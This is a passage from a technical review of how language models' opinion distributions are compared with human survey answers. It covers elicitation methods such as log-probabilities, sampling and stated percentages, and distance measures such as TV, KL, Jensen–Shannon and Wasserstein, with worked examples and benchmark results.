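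To see whether training had removed anything useful, they had GPT-4 rate how much of each base reply's content a chat reply covered, and how helpful the base reply was. Most of the content that the chat model left out came from unhelpful base replies. They concluded that training had combined the useful content of several base replies into one reply.

However, this comparison measures coverage of the base model's output, so it could not reveal that a response omitted a view people hold if the base model never expressed that view. The stance test also recognized only two sides, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues consider too unrealistic for a benchmark.

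Two later studies come close to testing this on newer models. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) clusters book reviews written by humans and models, and measures both coverage and distributional match on the same texts. It assigns each review to one perspective and counts the perspectives across the whole set, so its coverage score does not show whether a single answer has become broader. OvertonBench includes the human views that Lake and colleagues lacked, but all eight models it tests had already been through assistant training. A full test on current models would collect OvertonBench's ratings for base and assistant versions of the same model, preferably with replies of similar length.

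### When a small minority's view counts

Two choices largely decide whether a rare view affects the score: how many people must hold it, and how much weight it gets. In the example with five views, the reply contained A, B, D and one unsupported view. Raising the minimum level of support changes its scores as follows:

| Minimum support | Views that count | Coverage | Validity | Coverage weighted by support |
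|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D, E | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 8% | A, B, C, D | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 15% | A, B, C | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

If a view must be held by at least 8 percent of people to count, E is excluded, and coverage improves because the reply had left E out. If the minimum is 15 percent, D is excluded too, and the reply's validity falls because it includes D, even though one person in ten holds that view.

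In OvertonBench, the minimum group size is one, three or five people, whichever gives the most clearly separated groups on a question, so one person's view can count as a group on some questions but not on others. On a question about whether Russia is an ally, the algorithm found eight groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four, for a coverage of 0.50. But coverage weighted by group size was 0.07 for Claude and 0.86 for Llama. With about 60 participants, 7 percent is four people, so each of the four views that Claude covered belonged to a single person. A single rating of 4 from any of these people was enough to add an eighth to Claude's unweighted coverage.

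Equal weighting also makes the score depend on how finely the algorithm divides opinion. Wu and Bodhwani point out that in systems that combine several models, splitting one perspective into two increases its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. Similarly, if the algorithm here split A into two views and the reply covered both, the reply's coverage would rise from 3/5 to 4/6.

Weighting by support removes this effect, since the two halves of A would together still count for 40 percent. But it also makes small minorities almost irrelevant to the score. A reply that never mentioned D or E would still have a weighted coverage of 0.85. Poole-Dayan and colleagues publish both versions, so readers can at least see whether a high score comes from a few very small groups or from one very large one.

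### False balance

Coverage ignores how prominently a reply presents each view. A reply gets the same score whether it mentions E, which has 5 percent support, in passing or gives it as much space as A. If developers train for coverage, the score does not discourage giving E and A equal space, and readers may conclude that opinion is evenly divided. A reviewer of PLURALEVAL raised a related objection, that a pluralism score based on the Overton window should account for popularity. Mundada and colleagues replied that research on language models generally uses the unweighted definition, and that some of their other tests do measure popularity.

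A model can only apply the remedy mentioned earlier, stating each view's support, if it knows the shares. In one of those tests, GPT-4.1 had to pick the more popular of two opinions from the threads about personal conflicts, judged by Reddit votes. It was right 77.4 percent of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2 percent when the prompt included a user's belief. A model that gets the order wrong so often is unlikely to give reliable percentages from memory, so it would do better to quote a survey. Reddit votes are also a poor guide to national opinion.

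Even accurate percentages show only how popular each view is. A view held by 40 percent of people can be poorly supported by the facts, and on such questions a response also needs to state how strong the evidence is.

Models can also make the opposite error and present a disputed matter as settled. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tested four models on 1,139 disputed factual claims from Wikidata, an open database. None of the models reliably acknowledged the dispute, and reasoning mode did more harm than good. Discouraging models from presenting several positions, to prevent false balance, could make this problem worse.

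## Obtaining a model's distribution of answers

There are four common ways to measure the share a model gives to each option of a closed question, and the choice of method can affect the score more than the choice of model.

### Four methods

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it becomes shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | The question with lettered options and a request for one letter | A probability for each possible next token | Rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to one |
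| Repeated answers | The question, sent many times, often with a different persona (a short profile of an imagined respondent) | One answer per call | Count the answers |
| Answer sequence | The question and a request for, say, 30 answers from a group | One string of letters, such as ABBACADB | Count the letters |
| Verbalized distribution | The question and a request for the percentages in a group | A percentage for each option | Use the percentages as they stand |

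Software usually reports a model's next-token probabilities as logarithms, called log-probabilities. Suppose that for the worry item, a model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.72, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.02, and the remaining 0.04 to other tokens. Dividing the four probabilities by their sum, 0.96, gives the distribution (0.75, 0.17, 0.06, 0.02). This method needs only one call to the model, but not every provider discloses the probabilities. If the four letters total only 0.10 because the model was about to write a sentence or decline, rescaling hides this, and the result describes answers that the model would rarely give.

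If a researcher sends the same prompt repeatedly and accepts only an option letter, the distribution of answers approaches the one computed from log-probabilities. The two methods give different results when each call has a different persona or when the model answers in its own words. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) removed the options, had models reply as if in an interview, and used another model to assign each reply to an option. Those assignments agreed only moderately well with an expert's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

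Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that an answer sequence is not a series of random draws, though it looks like one. They told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which distribution to follow and asked for ten separate lists of 20 outcomes. The items came in nearly the same order in all ten lists, and coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. The model seems to lay out the right proportions in a fixed pattern. For the worry item, a list of 30 can match the population exactly, with 12, 9, 6 and 3 answers. A sequence is therefore closer to a verbalized distribution than to repeated answers.

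A verbalized distribution also takes one call and has no noise from counting sampled answers. But it is a forecast of other people's answers, and it need not match the answers the model gives when it has to pick an option itself.

### Option order, letters, temperature and refusals

Models can favor an option because of its position in the list. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three small models on 158 OpinionQA questions about gender, with the options for each question in six orders. The order strongly affected how well every model matched the human answers, but no single order was consistently best. Orders that began with "Refused" generally made the match worse.

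The usual remedy for option-order effects is to average over several orders, but this can improve a model's score even when its answers contain no information about how people answer. Suppose a model ignores the content of the worry item and always assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 to the four positions. In the original order, its total variation distance (TV) from the human answers is 0.30. If every option appears equally often in every position, the model's average probability for each option is 0.25, and the distance falls to 0.20.

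Jang and colleagues used order effects to make simulated respondents more varied. They had GPT-4o answer 100 OpinionQA questions as 100 personas, and varied the option order, wording and persona placement between calls. The average total variation distance (TV) fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Flattening may explain part of this gain, but not all of it, because the correlation between simulated and real differences between Democrats and Republicans also rose, from 0.57 to 0.68.

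A model may also favor the letter "A" itself. A researcher can separate the effects of position and letter by changing the labels while keeping the options in the same order. Reordering the options under fixed letters doesn't separate them, because it changes an option's position and letter together. Free-text answers avoid both effects, but the judge that sorts them can make errors.

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose a model's shares for the worry item are (0.86, 0.10, 0.02, 0.02) at temperature 1. At temperature 2 they are about (0.61, 0.21, 0.09, 0.09), and at temperature 0 the model always answers "a lot". Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces the TV from 0.46 to 0.21, but "a lot" is still the most likely answer.

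Raising the temperature often does little to spread out a model's answers, because one option already has almost all the probability. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, it answered A in all 200 calls. They calculate that a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the provider allows at most 2.

Refusals can be dropped or counted as a separate answer, and the choice affects the measured distance. Suppose 100 calls with the worry item produce 48, 16, 12 and 4 answers for its four options and 20 refusals. Dropping the refusals gives (0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05), at a TV of 0.20 from the human answers. Keeping them as a fifth answer that no person gave raises the distance to 0.28. Refusals are harder to count in free text. For example, the judge used by Merzlyakova and colleagues put replies that matched no option in the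 same category as explicit refusals. Models asked to verbalize a distribution can also fail to give a usable one. One of the open models that Jang and colleagues tested returned usable percentages for only 82 of 100 questions, and an average over those 82 is not strictly comparable with one over all 100.

### Comparing the methods on survey data

Meister and colleagues' benchmark, published in April 2025, is the main comparison of these methods. In its first test, which requires no knowledge of public opinion, GPT-4 is given the probability that a coin lands heads and asked to simulate a flip. The log-probabilities for heads and tails were often far from the stated value. GPT-4 came much closer when it generated a sequence of 30 flips or verbalized the distribution. The prompt contained the correct probability, so a poor log-probability score does not prove that a model lacks the relevant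 information.

For the main test, Meister and colleagues used their 100 OpinionQA questions with six US groups (Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people), their 100 GlobalOpinionQA questions with different countries, and the book ratings with four groups (by party and by sex). They steered the models either by persona, naming the group in the prompt ("Please simulate an answer from a group of Democrats"), or by examples, adding five related questions with that group's real answer shares.

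The table gives the TV averaged over data sets, groups and both kinds of steering. A lower TV is better. All five models date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations old.

| Model | Verbalized | Sequence of 30 | Log-probabilities | Log-probabilities, best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
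| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

Giving every option the same share would score 0.363. All three models with log-probability results did worse than that, although all five models beat it with the other two methods. The ranking of models also depends on the method, as GPT-4 is clearly better than GPT-3.5 when the models state percentages but clearly worse by log-probabilities. The last column is an optimistic estimate because the researchers used the human answers to choose each temperature.

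Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap:

gap = TV(sequence) / TV(verbalized) − 1.

For GPT-4, the gap is 0.278 / 0.229 − 1, or 21 percent. Claude Opus has the largest gap, at 44 percent, and GPT-3.5 the smallest, at 9 percent. But GPT-3.5 also gave the least accurate percentages, so a small gap does not by itself indicate good performance.

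Part of the gap could come from the length of the sequence. Thirty answers drawn at random from the true human distribution would still be 0.115 away from it on average, which is more than the difference between the two columns for any of the models. But if models match their answers to set proportions instead of drawing at random, as the lists from GPT-4o suggest, the error is much smaller. Rounding four shares to thirtieths adds at most about 0.03, which would leave most of the 0.099 difference for Claude Opus unexplained.

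Examples worked better than personas for every model except GPT-3.5. Personas also produced stereotypes in the book ratings. Real Democrats said they were "very unlikely" to read a given book 33 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for simulated ones. Examples greatly reduced this error. Steering was harder for book ratings than for OpinionQA, so success on openly political questions may not carry over to tastes that are loosely linked to a group.

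Meister and colleagues also had crowd workers guess the percentages for OpinionQA and the books, with four guesses per question. The guesses had an average TV of 0.250. On the same data, GPT-4's verbalized distribution did better, at 0.204, and GPT-3.5's did slightly worse, at 0.259. The researchers do not consider the workers' score a high standard, since people are known to misjudge the opinions of the other party and nobody would replace a survey with such guesses.

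### What assistant training changes

Jang and colleagues tracked how a model's answers lose variety at each stage of assistant training. They used OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from every training stage, and asked each version for one outcome at a time from a stated distribution. The average TV distance from the target was 0.236 for the base model and rose at each of three later stages, reaching 0.442. Instruction training had the same effect on another model, Qwen2.5, but more training on ordinary text and code did not.

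The same pattern appears with survey questions. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models with their assistant versions on 59 questions about the economy. When the models answered in free text as individual respondents, the base version's answers were closer to the human shares in every comparison. For the largest pair, the average TV was 0.274 for the base model and 0.427 for the assistant. When asked for percentages, the assistant did better, with an average TV of 0.185 against 0.223 for the base model.

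Base models are only a partial solution, since their sampled answers beat a uniform guess on total variation distance in just 11 of 21 comparisons. They also shrank the differences between demographic groups to about 70 percent of their real size, while the assistants roughly doubled them.

Personas do not restore the missing variety. In tests with GPT-4o, 57 percent of persona–question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 calls. Each persona listed only six attributes, and real people who share all six still disagree, even though any one of them might answer consistently. Drawing the personas from each question's actual respondents did not help, giving a TV of 0.48 compared with 0.46. Asking the model once for percentages gave a TV of 0.22.

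### When stated percentages and chosen answers disagree

Meister and colleagues conclude that log-probabilities understate what models can do and recommend other methods. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, object that a verbalized distribution may score well even when the model never picks the distribution's top answer. They call the log-probability distribution the model's behavior and the verbalized distribution its knowledge.

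Researchers asked three open models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions. The verbalized distribution and the one it was compared with had different top answers for 37 percent of the questions. Neither was clearly better at finding the answer most people gave, but the verbalized distributions scored better because they spread the remaining probability across the other answers more like people's responses.

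Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two:

mixture = w × log-probability distribution + (1 − w) × verbalized distribution.

Suppose that for the worry item, a model's log-probabilities give (0.90, 0.08, 0.01, 0.01) and its stated percentages are (0.33, 0.36, 0.20, 0.11). The model's most likely answer is "a lot", but "some" has the highest stated percentage. With a weight of w = 0.3 on the log-probabilities, the mixture is about (0.50, 0.28, 0.14, 0.08). The mixture's top answer is "a lot", and its TV from the human answers is 0.10, compared with 0.07 for the stated percentages and 0.50 for the log-probabilities.

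The researchers fit w to keep the mixture close to the stated percentages, with a penalty whenever the mixture's top answer differs from the one the model would choose. They tested this method with six models on the three data sets from Meister and colleagues. Evenness in the table is 0 if one option has a 100% share and 1 if all options have equal shares. It is 0.75 for the human answers.

| Distribution | Same top answer as the model's own choice | TV from human answers | Evenness |
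|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 71.6% | 28.8% | 0.85 |
| Mixture | 95.6% | 33.8% | 0.73 |
| Log-probabilities | 100% | about 51% | 0.32 |

The mixture raises agreement by 24 points but worsens TV by 5 points, which is a good tradeoff for someone who wants a single distribution with both properties. However, the fitting procedure rewards agreement, which depends only on the top answer. If a model picks "a lot" 99 percent of the time and the mixture gives that answer 45 percent, the two count as fully agreeing. The mixture also doesn't measure behavior, because no user would ever see answers in its proportions.

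The log-probabilities measure a narrow kind of behavior, because they come from a prompt that tells the model to play a member of a group and reply with one letter. Most chatbot users ask for neither, and multiple-choice results may not carry over to ordinary text. In a gender-bias test by Merzlyakova and colleagues, Mistral 7B was the most biased of three models when it chose from fixed options and the least biased when it wrote its own answers.

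### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

Newer models give accurate estimates when asked to state percentages. On the economic questions, Grief-Albert and colleagues measured a total variation distance (TV) of 0.142 for Claude Opus 4.6, about half the 0.271 that a uniform guess scored. In the older benchmark, which used different questions, the best result was 62 percent of the uniform score.

Progress in sampling is less consistent. Jang and colleagues asked newer models for single outcomes from five stated distributions. The average total variation distance from the target was 0.29 for GPT-5.4 and 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o. When the same models wrote a list of 20 outcomes, the distance was at most 0.05 for every model and target.

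In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models up to mid-2026 on a personality questionnaire with a five-point scale. They obtained sampled answers by having a model predict the answers of many individual people and pooling the predictions. They obtained the verbalized distribution by asking the model about the whole population. The scores are Wasserstein distances, which here measure the average number of steps along the scale that the model's answers must move to match the population's.

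| Model | Sampled, given demographics | Verbalized, same task | Sampled, given a person's 49 other answers | Verbalized, same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

When the models are given only a person's demographics, the sampled answers are still about twice as far from the human answers as the stated percentages are. The gap is somewhat smaller for Claude Opus 5 than for Opus 4.6 but larger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the older GPT-4.1, so it is not generally shrinking in newer models.

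When the prompt includes a person's 49 other answers, the gap reverses for all five models. These answers make the predictions differ from person to person, which restores much of the variety. A question about the whole population doesn't include this information, so the comparison favors sampling.

The first comparison has the opposite bias. A model that tries to predict one person's answer should choose the most likely option, so the pooled guesses vary too little even if each one is sensible. Some of the gap in the demographic task may therefore come from the prompt rather than from an inability to sample.

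The gap is also not inevitable. Centaur-70B, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, scored 0.43 on the demographic task with sampled answers and 0.78 with stated percentages.

### Matching the method to the claim

Testing whether a model can estimate a group's opinions requires a verbalized distribution. Verbalized distributions also suit survey forecasting, where the model's own choice of answer is irrelevant. A good score on either task does not support the claim that a chatbot weights its users' views in those proportions.

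To audit what users receive, a researcher should collect repeated free-text answers to the question as users would ask it, without a persona and at the product's normal temperature. Log-probabilities require less computation and are a suitable substitute if the product returns a single letter. Otherwise, they measure how the model answers multiple-choice questions. With either method, the researcher should vary the order of any listed options and report refusals separately.

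Simulated respondents need to be tested on their pooled answers, because results for current models show that a model can state accurate percentages without simulating respondents accurately. Meister and colleagues suggest having the model state the percentages and using ordinary software to draw answers at random from them. If the percentages are right, this gives the right spread of answers to each question. But drawing the answer to each question separately does not produce a coherent person, because it ignores how answers are related. For example, someone who worries a lot about one danger may be more likely to worry about another.

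## Measures of distance between two answer distributions

Once a researcher has the human shares and the model's shares for a question, a formula turns the two lists into one number. Several formulas are in common use, and they can disagree about which of two models is closer to people, because they treat different errors as serious. Two invented models, compared on the worry item, make the differences visible:

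| | A lot | Some | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Both models choose "a lot" ten percentage points more often than people do. In model A, those ten points come from "not at all", which it never chooses, and in model B they come from "some". In the formulas below, p(a) is the share of people who give answer a, q(a) is the corresponding share for the model, and Σ is the sum over all answers.

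### Total variation distance

TV = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

TV runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. For both models it is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, so ten of every hundred answers would have to change for either model to match the people. TV is also the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any answer or set of answers. Here, the answer "a lot" differs by that amount, at 0.50 against 0.40.

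TV's main weakness is that it measures only how many answers have to move, not where they go. Moving ten percentage points from one end of the scale to the other adds as much to TV as moving them to the next option. Removing an answer that 10% of people give adds as much as reducing a common answer by ten points. Models A and B therefore have the same TV.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) × ln[p(a) / q(a)]

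KL divergence from human to model measures how much worse the model's shares q predict people's answers than the true shares p do. Each time someone gives answer a, a prediction based on q receives a log loss of −ln q(a). KL is the average log loss from using q minus the average from using p. It is 0 for a perfect match and has no upper limit.

For model B, the two options with errors contribute 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.50) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.20), or −0.089 + 0.122, which gives a divergence of 0.032 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For model A, the divergence is infinite because the model gives zero probability to an answer that a tenth of people choose.

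One infinite value makes the average over a whole survey infinite. A researcher can avoid this by replacing zeros with a small number, but that number then largely determines the result. If model A's share for "not at all" becomes 1 percent, and the other shares are reduced to keep the total at 100 percent, the divergence is 0.15 nats. It rises to 0.37 with 0.1 percent and 0.60 with 0.01 percent, although nobody using these models would notice the difference between them.

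KL also depends on the direction. KL(q‖p), from model to human, is the extra penalty for using the human shares to predict the model's answers. It is 0.112 nats for model A and 0.030 for model B. The answer that the model never gives adds nothing to the value, but the value becomes infinite if the model gives an answer that nobody in the sample chose.

*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) warns that swapping the two distributions could change the conclusion about a model. On the worry item, for example, a uniform guess of 25 percent for each option has a KL from human to model of 0.106 nats, so it ranks ahead of model A, whose value is infinite. When KL is measured from model to human, model A ranks first, with 0.112 nats against 0.122 for the guess.

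### Jensen–Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both the infinite values and the choice of direction. It compares each distribution with their midpoint, m(a) = ½[p(a) + q(a)], and averages the results:

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The midpoint is never zero for an answer that either side gives, so JS is always finite. If a fair coin toss decides whether to draw an answer from the people or from the model, JS is the average amount of information that the answer alone gives about its source. With logarithms to base 2, it ranges from 0, when the answer gives no information about its source, to 1 bit, when the answer always identifies the source.

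JS is 0.054 bits for model A and 0.011 bits for model B. Most of the difference comes from "not at all", an answer that some people give but model A never does. JS values are hard to interpret. Few readers could say whether 0.054 bits is a large gap, and the number does not translate into a share of answers. The square root of JS, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0.23 for model A and 0.11 for model B.

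Hellinger distance has a similar pattern but a simpler formula:

H = √[½ Σ (√p(a) − √q(a))²]

Hellinger distance also runs from 0 to 1. It takes the square roots of the shares before comparing them, so a gap of a given size counts more when the shares are small. In model A, the fall from 10 percent to zero adds 0.100 to the sum, while the rise from 40 to 50 percent adds only 0.006. The distance is 0.23 for model A and 0.09 for model B. Like JS, it has no everyday unit. TV, KL, JS and Hellinger distance share the limitation that they don't change when the options are shuffled in the same way for both distributions.

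### Normalized Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance (WD) takes the order of the options into account. It treats the shares as piles of earth along the scale and measures the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of steps. On an ordered scale, there is a shortcut. Let P(k) be the share of people who choose one of the first k options, and Q(k) the same for the model. With N options,

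WD = |P(1) − Q(1)| + |P(2) − Q(2)| + … + |P(N−1) − Q(N−1)|

The largest possible WD is N − 1, when all the people's answers are at one end of the scale and all the model's answers are at the other. Dividing by N − 1 gives normalized WD, which runs from 0 to 1.

The running totals for people are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. For model A they are 0.50, 0.80 and 1.00, which gives a WD of 0.30 and a normalized WD of 0.10. For model B they are 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, which gives a WD of 0.10 and a normalized WD of 0.033. Model A's WD is three times as large because ten percentage points of its answers are shifted three steps from people's answers, the full length of the scale, while in model B ten points are shifted one step.

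Normalized WD is at most TV and at least TV divided by N − 1. Models A and B are at these two limits. With only two options, the limits are equal, so normalized WD equals TV.

| Measure | Range | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| KL, human to model (nats) | 0 to infinity | infinite | 0.032 |
| KL, model to human (nats) | 0 to infinity | 0.112 | 0.030 |
| JS divergence (bits) | 0 to 1 | 0.054 | 0.011 |
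| JS distance (base 2) | 0 to 1 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Hellinger distance | 0 to 1 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Normalized WD | 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.033 |

Model B scores better than model A on every measure except TV. Model A does worse on KL from human to model, JS and Hellinger distance mainly because it never gives one of the answers, and on WD because it moves probability farther along the scale. Model C, which answers (0.40, 0.30, 0.30, 0.00), separates these two effects. It never chooses "not at all" but puts those ten percentage points on the neighboring option. Its normalized WD is 0.033, as good as model B's, but its JS divergence is 0.057 bits, slightly worse than model A's, and its KL from human to model is infinite. Apart from needing an ordered scale, WD's main weakness is that it increases only slightly when a model omits an answer and gives the neighboring one instead.

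### Ordered scales, equal steps and "don't know"

The case for WD is strongest when opinions are concentrated. Santurkar and colleagues imagine a question that everyone answers "a great deal". One model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". TV is 1 and KL from human to model is infinite for both models, although the first is plainly nearer. On a four-point scale, normalized WD is 0.33 for the first and 1 for the second. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise prefers WD to KL and JS because its survey answers form an ordered scale.

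The argument fails for a list of options such as the economy, health care and a war, because these options have no correct order and WD depends on the order chosen. Many real questions fall between clearly ordered and unordered. Merzlyakova and colleagues estimate that only about 40 percent of the answer sets in OpinionQA are clearly ordered, though the original score treats nearly all of them as ordered. One of their doubtful cases is a question about women in leadership, where the options are more women than now but still fewer than men, about equal numbers, and more women than men.

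Even on a clearly ordered scale, Wasserstein distance (WD) requires a distance between neighboring options, and researchers usually number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on. On a question about how much people worry, this makes the step from "a lot" to "some" as long as the step from "a little" to "not at all". Respondents may not see these steps as equal, since only the last one separates people who worry from people who do not.

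If the last step were twice as long as the others, the options would be at 0, 1, 2 and 4. Models B and C, which tied under equal steps, would have normalized WDs of 0.025 and 0.05. Researchers can't determine the true spacing from the survey data, but they can recompute the score with a few plausible spacings and check whether the ranking of models changes.

"Don't know" has no natural place on the scale, so the researcher has to choose one arbitrarily, and the choice can change normalized WD. Suppose a fifth of respondents choose "don't know" and the others split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent across the four steps from "a lot" to "not at all", while a model gives those same four shares and never answers "don't know". Normalized WD is 0.15 if the researcher adds "don't know" as a fifth step after "not at all", and 0.10 if the researcher adds it before "a lot".

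A middle answer such as "neither good nor bad", by contrast, expresses a position. When such an answer comes last in the list, Santurkar and colleagues move it to the middle of the scale, so that "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad" become 1, 2 and 1.5. The greatest possible distance between two answers is then 1, so the divisor should also be 1. Dividing by N − 1 = 2 would keep the score at 0.5 or above, however bad the match.

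The safest way to handle "don't know" answers and refusals is to compute WD on the substantive answers alone and report the difference in non-answers alongside it. If the researcher wants to match non-answers too, TV or JS over all the options can include them without giving them an arbitrary position on the answer scale.

### Logarithms, square roots and published numbers

A reader who sees "one minus JS" in a paper needs to know two more things: whether JS is the divergence or its square root, and which logarithm the researchers used. For model A, the four combinations give these scores:

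| | Base 2 | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − JS divergence | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1 − JS distance | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All four cells compare the same model with the same people. The choice between Jensen-Shannon divergence and distance affects the score more here than most differences between competing models do. With natural logarithms, the divergence cannot exceed 0.69 and the distance cannot exceed 0.83, so a score of one minus the distance never falls below 0.17.

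Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state both choices, but the abbreviation "JSD" leaves the first one unclear because it can mean either the Jensen-Shannon distance or the Jensen-Shannon divergence. *Reward Model Perspectives* uses it for the distance. *Mind the Gap*, a study of opinion in Asia by Shankar, Vedanta S P and colleagues (2026), defines it as the divergence but calls it a distance in a figure caption.

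When a paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, a reader can sometimes work it out from raw counts. *RADIUS* (Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues, 2026), a set of measures for survey simulation, lists a question on limiting sugar that 1,455 people answered one way and 1,082 the other, while simulated respondents split 342 to 658. The reported JS divergence is 0.03, which matches the result with natural logarithms, whereas base 2 would give 0.04.

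Changing the logarithm base multiplies every divergence by the same constant, so a reader can easily convert a published average divergence to another base. The reader cannot convert it exactly to an average distance, because distance is the square root of divergence and the root has to be taken for each question before averaging. If two questions have divergences of 0 and 0.16, the average distance is 0.20, but the square root of the average divergence, 0.08, is about 0.28.

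### OpinionQA and its score

Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA score on normalized WD in 2023. For each question they compute

similarity = 1 − WD / (N − 1)

and they average it over questions. Refusals do not count toward N or WD. On the worry item, model A would score 0.90 and model B 0.967. The scale is generous in the sense that a uniform guess would still score 0.83 on this item.

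The researchers compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public and with 60 demographic groups. All 60 groups were closer to the public than any model was. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had extra training on human feedback, matched the public less well than davinci, an earlier model without that training.

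Human feedback also changed which groups OpenAI's models resembled. The base models were closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Ada, the smallest, scored 0.833 for similarity to people earning under $30,000 and 0.807 for similarity to those earning $100,000 or more. The later models moved toward liberal, educated and wealthier people. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 for similarity to liberals and 0.661 for similarity to the very conservative. All the models matched some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and Mormons.

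Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one answer. Santurkar and colleagues checked whose answer this was by sharpening each human distribution until nearly all its weight was on the most popular option. The model's answers came close to the sharpened distributions for liberals and moderates. For example, its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99 percent, which is higher than in any group of real Democrats. If only the top answers had been compared, the model would have seemed highly representative of Democrats.

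Telling the models to answer as one of 22 groups usually improved the match a little, but the gaps between groups remained. The group each model matched best also varied by topic. On a scale where 1 means that a model matches the same groups on every topic, the nine models scored between 0.39 and 0.62, and even generally liberal ones were closer to conservatives on religion.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) applied the same score to newer models, which stated percentages for 144 World Values Survey questions in 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the best average, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt. The rise from about 0.7 to 0.86 should not be read as two years of progress, because the questions, the populations and the way of obtaining the model's shares all changed along with the models.

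### GlobalOpinionQA and its score

Durmus and colleagues chose a different measure in the same year. Their similarity score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over the questions that people in a country answered. This measure treats the options as unordered, so "don't know" can stay in the list, but it ignores how far apart two answers are on an ordered scale. They note that their method would work with any other similarity measure.

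The only model tested was an Anthropic model, trained mostly on English text and then on human feedback and written principles. By default, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, its answers were far more concentrated on one option than those of any population. On the earlier question about democracy and the economy, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, far below the share in any of the three countries.

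Asking how someone from a named country would respond made the model's answers most similar to that country's on average, but an average over hundreds of questions can hide large errors on single questions. For example, about 31 percent of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable and 42 percent call it acceptable. When asked to answer as a Russian, the model gave 73.9 percent to "morally unacceptable" and 0.5 percent to "acceptable". Without the instruction, it had given "morally unacceptable" only 0.8 percent, so the instruction moved the model in the right direction but much too far.

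Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak the language. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of Russians. Liu, Kaneko and Chu later found that using the questionnaire's own language improved the match in over 82 percent of 240 comparisons. The two results are compatible because Durmus and colleagues looked at which country's answers were most similar to the model's, and a model's answers can move closer to those of Russians while remaining closer to those of Americans. The later study also used newer models, stated percentages and WD, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the measure alone.

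### When the measure changes the verdict

The clearest recent case comes from computer security. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, had six models reproduce an earlier survey of 20 practitioners who deal with security alarms. They scored the same answers in two ways. One minus the JS divergence showed high agreement between models and people. The other score was 1 / (1 + χ²), where

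χ² = Σ [q(a) − p(a)]² / p(a)

Under this chi-square score most models matched people poorly, and the ranking of the models changed too.

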